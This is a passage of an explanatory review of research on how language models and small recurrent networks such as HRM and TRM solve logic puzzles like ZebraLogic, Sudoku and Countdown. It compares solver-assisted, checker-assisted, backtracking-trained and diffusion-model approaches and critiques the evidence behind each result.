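The version of Qwen3-30B without long reasoning solved only 6.5% of the puzzles with more than 10¹⁰ arrangements by itself. With the solver, it solved 85.5% from a single translation, and 88.5% when it could revise its translated clues after the solver found that they allowed no solution or several. Qwen could evidently translate most of these puzzles correctly even though it couldn't solve them by itself.

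Tight token limits exaggerate the gap, though. The models had 4,096 tokens for each ZebraLogic answer, fewer than o1-preview used on average. Working alone, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B solved 35.5% of the puzzles, half the ordinary version's score. Skaisgiris and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning led it to focus on irrelevant details, but it may have run out of tokens instead.

Another of their results supports this simpler explanation. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, working with the solver and its feedback, succeeded on 33.5% of the puzzles with more than 10¹⁰ arrangements. It succeeded on 94% of a new set with 10¹⁸ to 10³⁰ arrangements. These larger puzzles were very unlikely to be easier to translate, but the model had 30,720 tokens for them.

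### Pencil puzzles and a rule checker

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) gives models a program that only reports which rules the current position breaks, whereas a solver does the entire search. The test contains 300 pencil-and-grid puzzles of 20 kinds, including Sudoku and Nurikabe. In Nurikabe, the player shades cells to leave islands whose sizes match their numbers. The shaded cells must all connect, and no two-by-two block may be fully shaded.

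The puzzles come from an online community whose members share puzzles but consider it bad manners to publish the solutions, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Waugh tested 51 models, the newest from early 2026. Each first had to give all its moves in a single answer. GPT-5.2's score in this mode depended heavily on its reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
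| None | 0.33% |
| Low | 2.3% |
| Medium | 9.3% |
| High | 20.7% |
| Extra high | 27.0% |

Waugh describes this as an 81-fold improvement, from 1 puzzle out of 300 without reasoning to 81 at extra-high effort. One more lucky success without reasoning would have halved that ratio. The steady rise from 7 puzzles at low effort to 81 at extra-high effort is better evidence that reasoning helped.

At the highest setting, 35% of requests to GPT-5.2 failed after one to four hours without returning an answer. The model solved about 42% of the puzzles in the requests that finished. That figure may overstate its ability, because the puzzles that took longest were probably the hardest.

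Waugh also asked what makes a puzzle hard for models. The number of moves in the solution explained only 9% of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle. The compressibility of the move list, measured with a standard compression program, explained 39%. In Waugh's interpretation, a compressible solution has a regular pattern that a model can continue, while an irregular one requires a new decision at each step. This fits Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule generates thousands of moves. But compression programs tend to shrink long texts more than short ones, so the measure isn't independent of length.

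### How much of the search the checker does

In the other mode, a model could make moves, ask the checker about the current position, and reset the board. The checker might report that two shaded cells touch, and where. Most models tried 30 puzzles of four kinds, and the strongest tried 84 covering all 20 kinds. Approximate Labs, where Waugh works, describes both modes as simple baselines without heavy prompt engineering.

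Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking went from solving 0.3% of the 300 puzzles to solving 30.0% of the 30 puzzles. It had solved none of those 30 in a single answer, so it gained nine puzzles. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort rose from 17 to 47 of the same 84 puzzles (20.2% to 56.0%), while Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking rose only from 24 to 28. Waugh ran each test only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

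The checker does only one of a DPLL solver's jobs, which is detecting conflicts. The model still has to choose each move, work out what it implies, and decide what to undo when a rule is broken. The checker detects a wrong guess only when the position breaks a rule, which may happen many moves later.

A model could use the checker to search without reasoning, by trying every option in order and backing up whenever a move breaks a rule. This would usually take far too many moves, as it did for the basic Sudoku solver in t-dillon's comparison. Half of the attempts with Waugh's checker took 29 turns or fewer, and the longest took 1,221.

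The checker was also of little use to some models. With it, GPT-5.2 without reasoning solved none of the 30 puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.5 without extended thinking solved one. Both models had the same tools as Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6's nine successes must have depended on its own ability as well as the tools.

Success in this mode therefore depends on both the model and the checker, and we can't determine from the scores how much each contributed. Besides getting error reports, a model working in turns doesn't have to remember the board, because the program keeps track of it, and a model without extended thinking can reason in the text it writes between moves. Opus 4.6 may have gained as much from these two advantages as from the checker. Waugh could separate the effects by giving models the same board and the same number of turns but no error reports.

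The three kinds of outside help leave the model with different amounts of work:

| Outside help | What the model still has to do | Example | Alone | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the solution picks from 128 attempts | Find the full solution in one attempt | GPT-4o on ZebraLogic | 31.7% | 69.1% |
| A checker reports broken rules | Choose moves and decide what to undo | GPT-5.2 on 84 pencil puzzles | 20.2% | 56.0% |
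| An exact solver finds the solution | Translate the clues | Qwen3-30B on ZebraLogic, with feedback | 70.9% | 95.0% |

### Rebuilding the structure of written reasoning

A model's written reasoning might show more directly how much of the work the model did itself. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to turn this reasoning into a graph. They first tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle, with five puzzles of each kind at each difficulty level.

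| Model | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average tokens, hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 5.7% | 19,862 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 0% | 36,787 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 1.0% | 61,307 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% | 0% | 23,609 |

Berdoz and colleagues conclude that more computation alone won't solve the hard puzzles, but Kimi K2's results leave room for doubt. Its answers to the hard Light Up puzzles averaged exactly 65,536 tokens, or 2¹⁶, so every attempt evidently ran into a limit. GPT-5, by contrast, wrote less on the harder puzzles of some kinds. On Magnets puzzles, it wrote about 14,500 tokens at the normal level and solved all five, but wrote only 3,400 at the hard level and solved none.

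Some failures probably have nothing to do with reasoning. GPT-5 solved none of the five easy Sudoku puzzles but all five normal ones and four of the five hard ones. Kimi K2 also failed every easy puzzle and solved four of the normal ones. A faulty prompt or answer format would explain these results better than a lack of ability.

To build a graph, Berdoz and colleagues use pattern matching and GPT-5.2 to break the reasoning into single claims, such as "there is a tent in row 3, column 4". GPT-5-mini then looks for the earlier claims that each claim follows from and draws arrows from them to it. Finally, a program checks the claims against the puzzle's clues and solution.

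They analysed these graphs for only one of the 21 kinds of puzzle, Tents, in which the player places tents next to trees. The main sample was 85 correct solutions by the three open models, on grids from four-by-four to seven-by-seven. They left out GPT-5 because OpenAI doesn't publish its reasoning.

To measure how focused the reasoning is, they give equal weight to every claim that doesn't follow from another and let the weight flow along the arrows. The efficiency of the graph is

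η = (log V − H) / (log V − log S)

where V is the number of claims, S is the number needed to state the solution, and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the weight spreads. If it spreads evenly over all the claims, H equals log V and η is 0. If it spreads evenly over only as many claims as the solution needs, η is 1.

Efficiency had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05). Longer answers tended to contain more checking relative to the reasoning that produced the solution, with a correlation of 0.53. So a model that writes more on a harder puzzle may be rechecking a solution it has already found rather than exploring more possibilities.

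Berdoz and colleagues also compared 10 failed attempts with 35 successful ones on grids of the same sizes:

| Average per attempt | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 168 | 256 |
| Width of the graph | 113 | 195 |
| Correct claims | 90% | 78% |
| Claims that support the solution | 43% | 33% |
| Efficiency η | 0.127 | 0.055 |

The first error also came about half as far into the reasoning in failed attempts as in successful ones. Berdoz and colleagues infer that the failed attempts were unfocused from early on, rather than derailed by an isolated late mistake. An early error could also have caused the lack of focus, since a model that has gone wrong will meet contradictions and write more claims while trying to resolve them. The comparison includes only 10 failures, which is too few to settle the question.

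The graphs show little about backtracking. Their arrows run only from a claim to its consequences, so a return to an earlier guess is not recorded separately. A wide graph can come from a careful search through many branches or from aimless repetition. The arrows are also imperfect. When the researchers checked 200 inferences by hand, 151 were fully correct, and most of the others lacked a premise.

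As with R1's written search, a better test is whether the board returns to its earlier state after the model backtracks. Berdoz and colleagues don't check claims about a partly filled board because they found it too hard to track the board reliably from the text. Waugh's checker mode avoids this problem because the program records the board after every move, including moves the model takes back.

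## Small networks trained on Sudoku

Researchers who test a commercial language model rarely know which puzzles were in its training data, and they usually can't look inside it to see how it reached an answer. With small networks trained from scratch on Sudoku, researchers choose every training puzzle and can record the network's hidden state, the list of numbers it carries from one step to the next. They can also test claims about search directly by restarting the network from a different state and seeing where it ends up.

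Most Sudoku collections are too easy for this purpose. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, note that elementary techniques solve every puzzle in the most widely used one. They combined 1.1 million easier puzzles with 3.1 million from harder collections, including some that enthusiasts consider exceptionally difficult. Their main training set, Sudoku-Extreme, is a sample of 1,000 puzzles. The fast solver tdoku makes an average of 22 wrong guesses per puzzle on these puzzles, compared with 0.45 on a set of recent handmade ones. No test puzzle is equivalent to a training puzzle, such as a copy with the digits renamed, and a network gets credit only if its whole grid is right.

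### Repeated passes over a grid

Wang and colleagues designed the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) to do many steps of computation without writing anything down. It has 27 million parameters, split between two modules of four layers each, and works as follows:

1. The network reads all 81 cells, including the blanks.
2. The first module updates its hidden state twice, and then the second module updates its own state once, using the result. The network does this twice, which completes one pass.
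3. The network produces a complete grid from the second module's state.
4. The next pass starts from the state the last one left behind, for up to 16 passes.

Each pass applies 24 layers, so 16 passes apply 384. Training compares the grid from every pass with the solution, so the network learns to improve whatever state it starts from.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced a simpler model, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM uses one two-layer network and keeps its current answer and a set of numerical working notes between steps. It updates the notes six times, then revises the answer once, and repeats this three times per pass.

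| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (19 million for mazes) | 87.4% | 0% |

In Maze-Hard, the task is to find the shortest route through a 30-by-30 maze. The best Sudoku network, a version of TRM, solves none of these mazes. It replaces attention with fixed connections between positions, which suit a small grid where the same cells always share a row. Its high Sudoku score therefore depends partly on a design that fits Sudoku.

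DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini solved none of the puzzles in either test. This isn't a fair comparison of reasoning ability, because the small networks had trained only on the type of puzzle being tested, and Claude was limited to about 8,000 tokens. The comparison with the ordinary transformer is fairer because it trained on the same puzzles as HRM. It scored zero. When Wang and colleagues trained it on all 3.8 million puzzles, it reached only 16.9%, while HRM was nearly perfect with that much data.

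Wang and colleagues looked at the grids HRM produced at intermediate steps to see how it solved the puzzles. HRM placed digits that broke a rule and later changed them, and the researchers thought this resembled a depth-first search with backtracking. They didn't claim to have identified the algorithm. A changed digit is weak evidence of backtracking, because a solver that backtracks also removes everything it had inferred from the wrong guess.

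### Failures on nearly complete grids

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, gave HRM completed grids with only one row or one cell blanked. HRM often found the answer in the first few passes and then replaced it with a wrong one. It kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it never found the answer, even with a single blank cell, and it could also overwrite digits given in the puzzle.

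A network may fail on a hard puzzle because it needed more passes, made an unlucky guess or lost track of a long deduction. None of these can explain a failure on a puzzle with one blank, where the only step is to see which digit is missing from the row, so that failure is at least as informative as one on a hard puzzle. A DPLL solver that can solve hard puzzles can always solve easy ones, because it uses the same propagation step on both. Since HRM failed on a puzzle with one blank, it evidently hadn't learned a procedure that works on any grid.

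HRM may still have learned a method that works on hard grids. It rereads the original clues at every pass and never receives its own partly filled grid as a new puzzle, so it had never been given an input with 80 clues. Language models can also fail easy puzzles because of a faulty prompt or answer format, which is probably why GPT-5 failed easy Sudoku puzzles but solved harder ones. That doesn't explain HRM's failure on easy puzzles, because its input has the same format at every difficulty.

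Ren and Liu trace the instability to a shortcut in HRM's training. Let F be one pass, x the puzzle and z the hidden state. Once the network has found the solution, its state z* should stop changing:

z* = F(z*, x)

Such a state is called a fixed point. A parameter's exact effect on z* is its direct effect in a single pass multiplied by (I − J)⁻¹, where J describes how a small change in the state before a pass alters the state after it. HRM's training leaves this factor out, which saves a great deal of memory. But the formula applies only at a fixed point, and nothing in the training ensures that the network reaches one. Jolicoeur-Martineau had similar doubts and trained TRM by backpropagating through a full cycle of updates instead. With HRM's approximation, TRM's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 56.5%.

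Ren and Liu fixed the instability by adding a simplified copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, and the failures on easy puzzles disappeared. But accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose only from 55.0% to 59.9%, so most of HRM's failures on hard puzzles must have had another cause.

### Sudden jumps and false solutions

HRM's error, averaged over many puzzles, falls smoothly from one pass to the next, as if the model were gradually refining its answers. On a single puzzle, however, the error drops quickly at first, stays level for many passes, and then either falls abruptly to zero or never reaches it.

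Averaging across puzzles can hide such jumps. Suppose each pass has a 5% chance of solving any still unsolved puzzle. After 16 passes, the network will have solved about 56% of the puzzles, and the average error will have fallen smoothly, even though the error on each solved puzzle dropped all at once.

Ren and Liu conclude, partly from the jumps, that HRM is guessing rather than reasoning. The jumps alone don't support this, because a backtracking solver's error would also stay level and then drop. The solver makes no lasting progress while it explores a wrong branch, but once it guesses correctly, propagation can quickly fill the rest of the grid.

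HRM's behavior during the level stretch is better evidence. Ren and Liu plotted its hidden state and found that it often settled near a point corresponding to a wrong grid, whereas a systematic search would rule that grid out and move on. Sometimes the state left that point after many passes and went straight to the solution, and sometimes it stayed for good. For one puzzle, they started the network from many different states. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two passes if it started closer to the correct point, but if it started closer to the false one, it stayed there for a long and unpredictable number of passes.

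The false solutions seem to be grids with few broken rules. Ren and Liu counted the surplus digits in every row, column and box, so a row with three 5s adds 2 to the total. In the puzzle they examined, this count was lower at the false solution than at nearby states, and it rose slightly on the way to the correct solution before falling to zero.

This pattern resembles local search, which starts with a complete assignment and changes it bit by bit to reduce the number of violated constraints. Local search can solve hard problems, but it gets stuck when every small change makes things worse, and it can't prove that a problem has no solution. If HRM works this way, it is doing more than guessing, but it isn't doing depth-first search. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises the number of conflicts. Their plots also compress a large hidden state into two dimensions,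 which can make separate states look close together.

### Many attempts instead of one

If HRM fails because it gets stuck, starting it from a different point should help. HRM always gives the same answer to the same input, so Ren and Liu varied both the input and the network. They renamed the digits of each puzzle to make nine equivalent versions and ran ten copies of the network saved at different points in the second half of training. They then took a majority vote among the attempts in which the network signalled that it was finished.

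| Attempts | Original training | With simplified puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten saved copies | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Renamed digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

The simplified training puzzles added 5 points when HRM had one attempt and 15 points when it had several attempts using ten saved copies of the model.

Ren and Liu argue that extra attempts would matter less to a solver that reasons its way through a problem. This is true if the solver has unlimited time, but one that has to stop early can also benefit from a different starting point. For example, renaming a puzzle's digits can change how much work the optimiser HiGHS does, even though its method is sound. HRM's gain does show that its success depends on the names of the digits, which have no logical significance, despite its training on puzzles with renamed digits.

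HRM failed differently on mazes. It usually solved them in the first few passes or not at all, and most failures came from instability rather than false solutions. The same two methods raised its accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%, and almost all of the gain came from the saved copies.

### Training with and without backtracking

Instead of inferring a method from hidden states, researchers can teach a network to write out its search and compare it with one that has learned only from solutions. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, did this with small transformers on Sudoku and on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, one can make 96 from 86, 28, 13 and 31:

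86 + 28 = 114 
31 − 13 = 18 
114 − 18 = 96

The backtracking models learned from depth-first searches that included every dead end, and the direct models learned from the same searches with the dead ends removed. In the test, a backtracking model wrote one long search, while a direct model made many separate attempts and succeeded if any was right. Qin and colleagues compared the two at equal amounts of computation.

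The backtracking models did better on Sudoku and the direct models did better on Countdown. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to search depth. A Countdown game with four numbers takes only three operations and has 1,152 possible sequences, so a few independent attempts can cover many of them. A hard Sudoku leaves 50 to 60 cells to fill, and a model that can't backtrack can't recover from an early mistake.

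They tested this explanation by changing the depth of both games. They made Countdown deeper by joining two games end to end, so that the player had to reach an intermediate number first. The direct models' lead shrank and sometimes reversed. They made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells of each puzzle, and the backtracking model's lead shrank at 38 million parameters. At 17 million, the two models were close on both versions of Sudoku, and the result was unclear.

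These tests support the explanation, but the number of blank cells is a rough measure of search depth, since singles alone can fill 60 cells without a guess. Extra clues also shorten the text a model has to write, so the lead may have shrunk because models had fewer chances to make a mistake. With 200 test problems per game, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points.

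The backtracking models also copied the weaknesses of the search they had learned from. That search solved only 57% of Countdown games, and the models tended to make many mistakes on the same games as the search did. Making them larger didn't help, whereas larger direct models kept improving. When Qin and colleagues left out one step of each written search, the model did about as well as the direct one, so it could evidently work out that step without writing it down.

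Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of imitation, removed these limits on the backtracking model. Its accuracy on Countdown rose to nearly 70%, well above that of the search it had imitated, and its pattern of mistakes no longer matched that search's. The direct model's first-attempt accuracy rose to just over 40%, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them hardly helped. Qin and colleagues didn't repeat this experiment on Sudoku.

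### Filling in the most confident cell first

A masked diffusion model starts with all the blank cells hidden and can fill them in any order. It usually fills the cell it is most confident about, then uses the updated grid to choose the next one. Standard versions never change a cell once they have filled it.

This works well while propagation can solve the puzzle, because the most confident cell is likely to be one the constraints already force. When singles run out, the most confident cell may be only the best guess. The model then proceeds like a DPLL solver that can guess and propagate but not backtrack. If a puzzle needs five guesses and the preferred digit is right 70% of the time, the model gets all five right 17% of the time.

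Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, show how confidence can mislead a model even when no guess is needed. In the sum 4628 + 3375, for example, the units make 13 and carry a 1. The next two columns each add up to 9, so both pass the carry along, and the answer is 8003. A model that fills in the leading digit first may add only 4 + 3 and confidently write 7.

Each column adds up to 9 with probability 1/10, so long runs of such columns are rare in random sums. A model can therefore learn to look only a few columns to the right and still be almost always correct. In a 32-digit sum, the chance that any digit depends on more than eight columns to its right is below one in a million. All but one of the training methods Kim and No tried gave at least 99.9% accuracy on random sums, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the shortcut.

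Kim and No compared a standard model, trained on answers with random digits hidden, with one trained by a method called PUMA. PUMA trains a model on the partly filled answers that arise when the model fills in its most confident choices first. On sums with runs of at least 28 columns, the standard model scored 99.2% and the PUMA model 90.8%. Both scored 100% when they had to work from right to left. Nearly all the errors were off by exactly 1, at the digit just past the run, and the model's average confidence in these wrong digits was 99.7%.

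On Sudoku, the result was partly the reverse. Kim and No graded each puzzle by the number of guesses the solver tdoku made, and measured the share of blank cells filled correctly. For the hardest 1% of puzzles in the collection, tdoku needs at least 102 guesses.

| Training | Order of filling | All test puzzles | 102 guesses or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Most confident first | 62.9% | 35.7% |
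| Standard | Random | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| Standard | Order a solver would use | 57.8% | 36.9% |
| PUMA | Most confident first | 75.3% | 60.9% |
| PUMA | Random | 59.9% | 43.2% |
| PUMA | Order a solver would use | 63.1% | 45.2% |

For the standard model, filling the most confident cell first helped overall but not on the hardest puzzles. We would expect this if the model's confidence identified forced cells but was little use for guesses. The PUMA model, however, gained 18 points on the hardest puzzles from the same order. Kim and No therefore count Sudoku as a success for this kind of training. Each correct digit narrows the choices in its row, column and box, so the most confident cell is often one that a solver would also fill next.

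The PUMA model may still have solved few of the hardest puzzles. A grid has about 56 blanks, and a model could get 61% of them right without ever completing a grid. Both models had also trained mostly on easy and medium puzzles, so their lower accuracy on the hardest ones may come partly from limited training on such puzzles rather than from the number of guesses.

### From small networks to language models

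The confidence shortcut also appears in a full-sized language model. Kim and No tested LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, on sums with runs of 8, 20 and 28 columns. It got 165 of 180 right when it filled in its most confident digits first. They then trained a separate program to pick out digits whose carry was already settled, and LLaDA got 179 right when it filled those in first. It could already work out nearly all the digits, but it often filled them in in the wrong order.

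Most leading language models write from left to right, so they don't choose which position to fill. They can run into the same problem if they have to give the first digit of a sum immediately, but a reasoning model can avoid it by working out the carries in text before it answers. It can also correct a mistake by writing a new version, which a standard masked diffusion model can't do.

Qin and colleagues' experiment is closer to how developers train reasoning models, and it suggests that a model can improve on the searches it learned from when rewarded for correct answers. This fits DeepSeek-R1's improvement over V3 on random 3-SAT, which Hazra and colleagues attributed to reinforcement learning. But the Countdown model had only 17 million parameters and was not trained on ordinary text. The better approach could easily be different for a model that already knows several ways to search.

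HRM's false solutions are harder to relate to current language models because HRM revises a whole grid in its hidden state, whereas a reasoning model adds to a text that stays in its input. The tests would transfer easily, since an experimenter could give a language model nearly completed puzzles, rename the symbols, and plot its progress on single problems instead of averages.

Hidden passes like HRM's may become more common in language models, since GPT-6 Astra reportedly loops through its layers too. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reasoning in hidden states removes the most accessible record of how a model reached its answer. The study instead tests how altering HRM's hidden states during a puzzle changes its answers. Outside researchers can do this only with models whose developers release the parameters.
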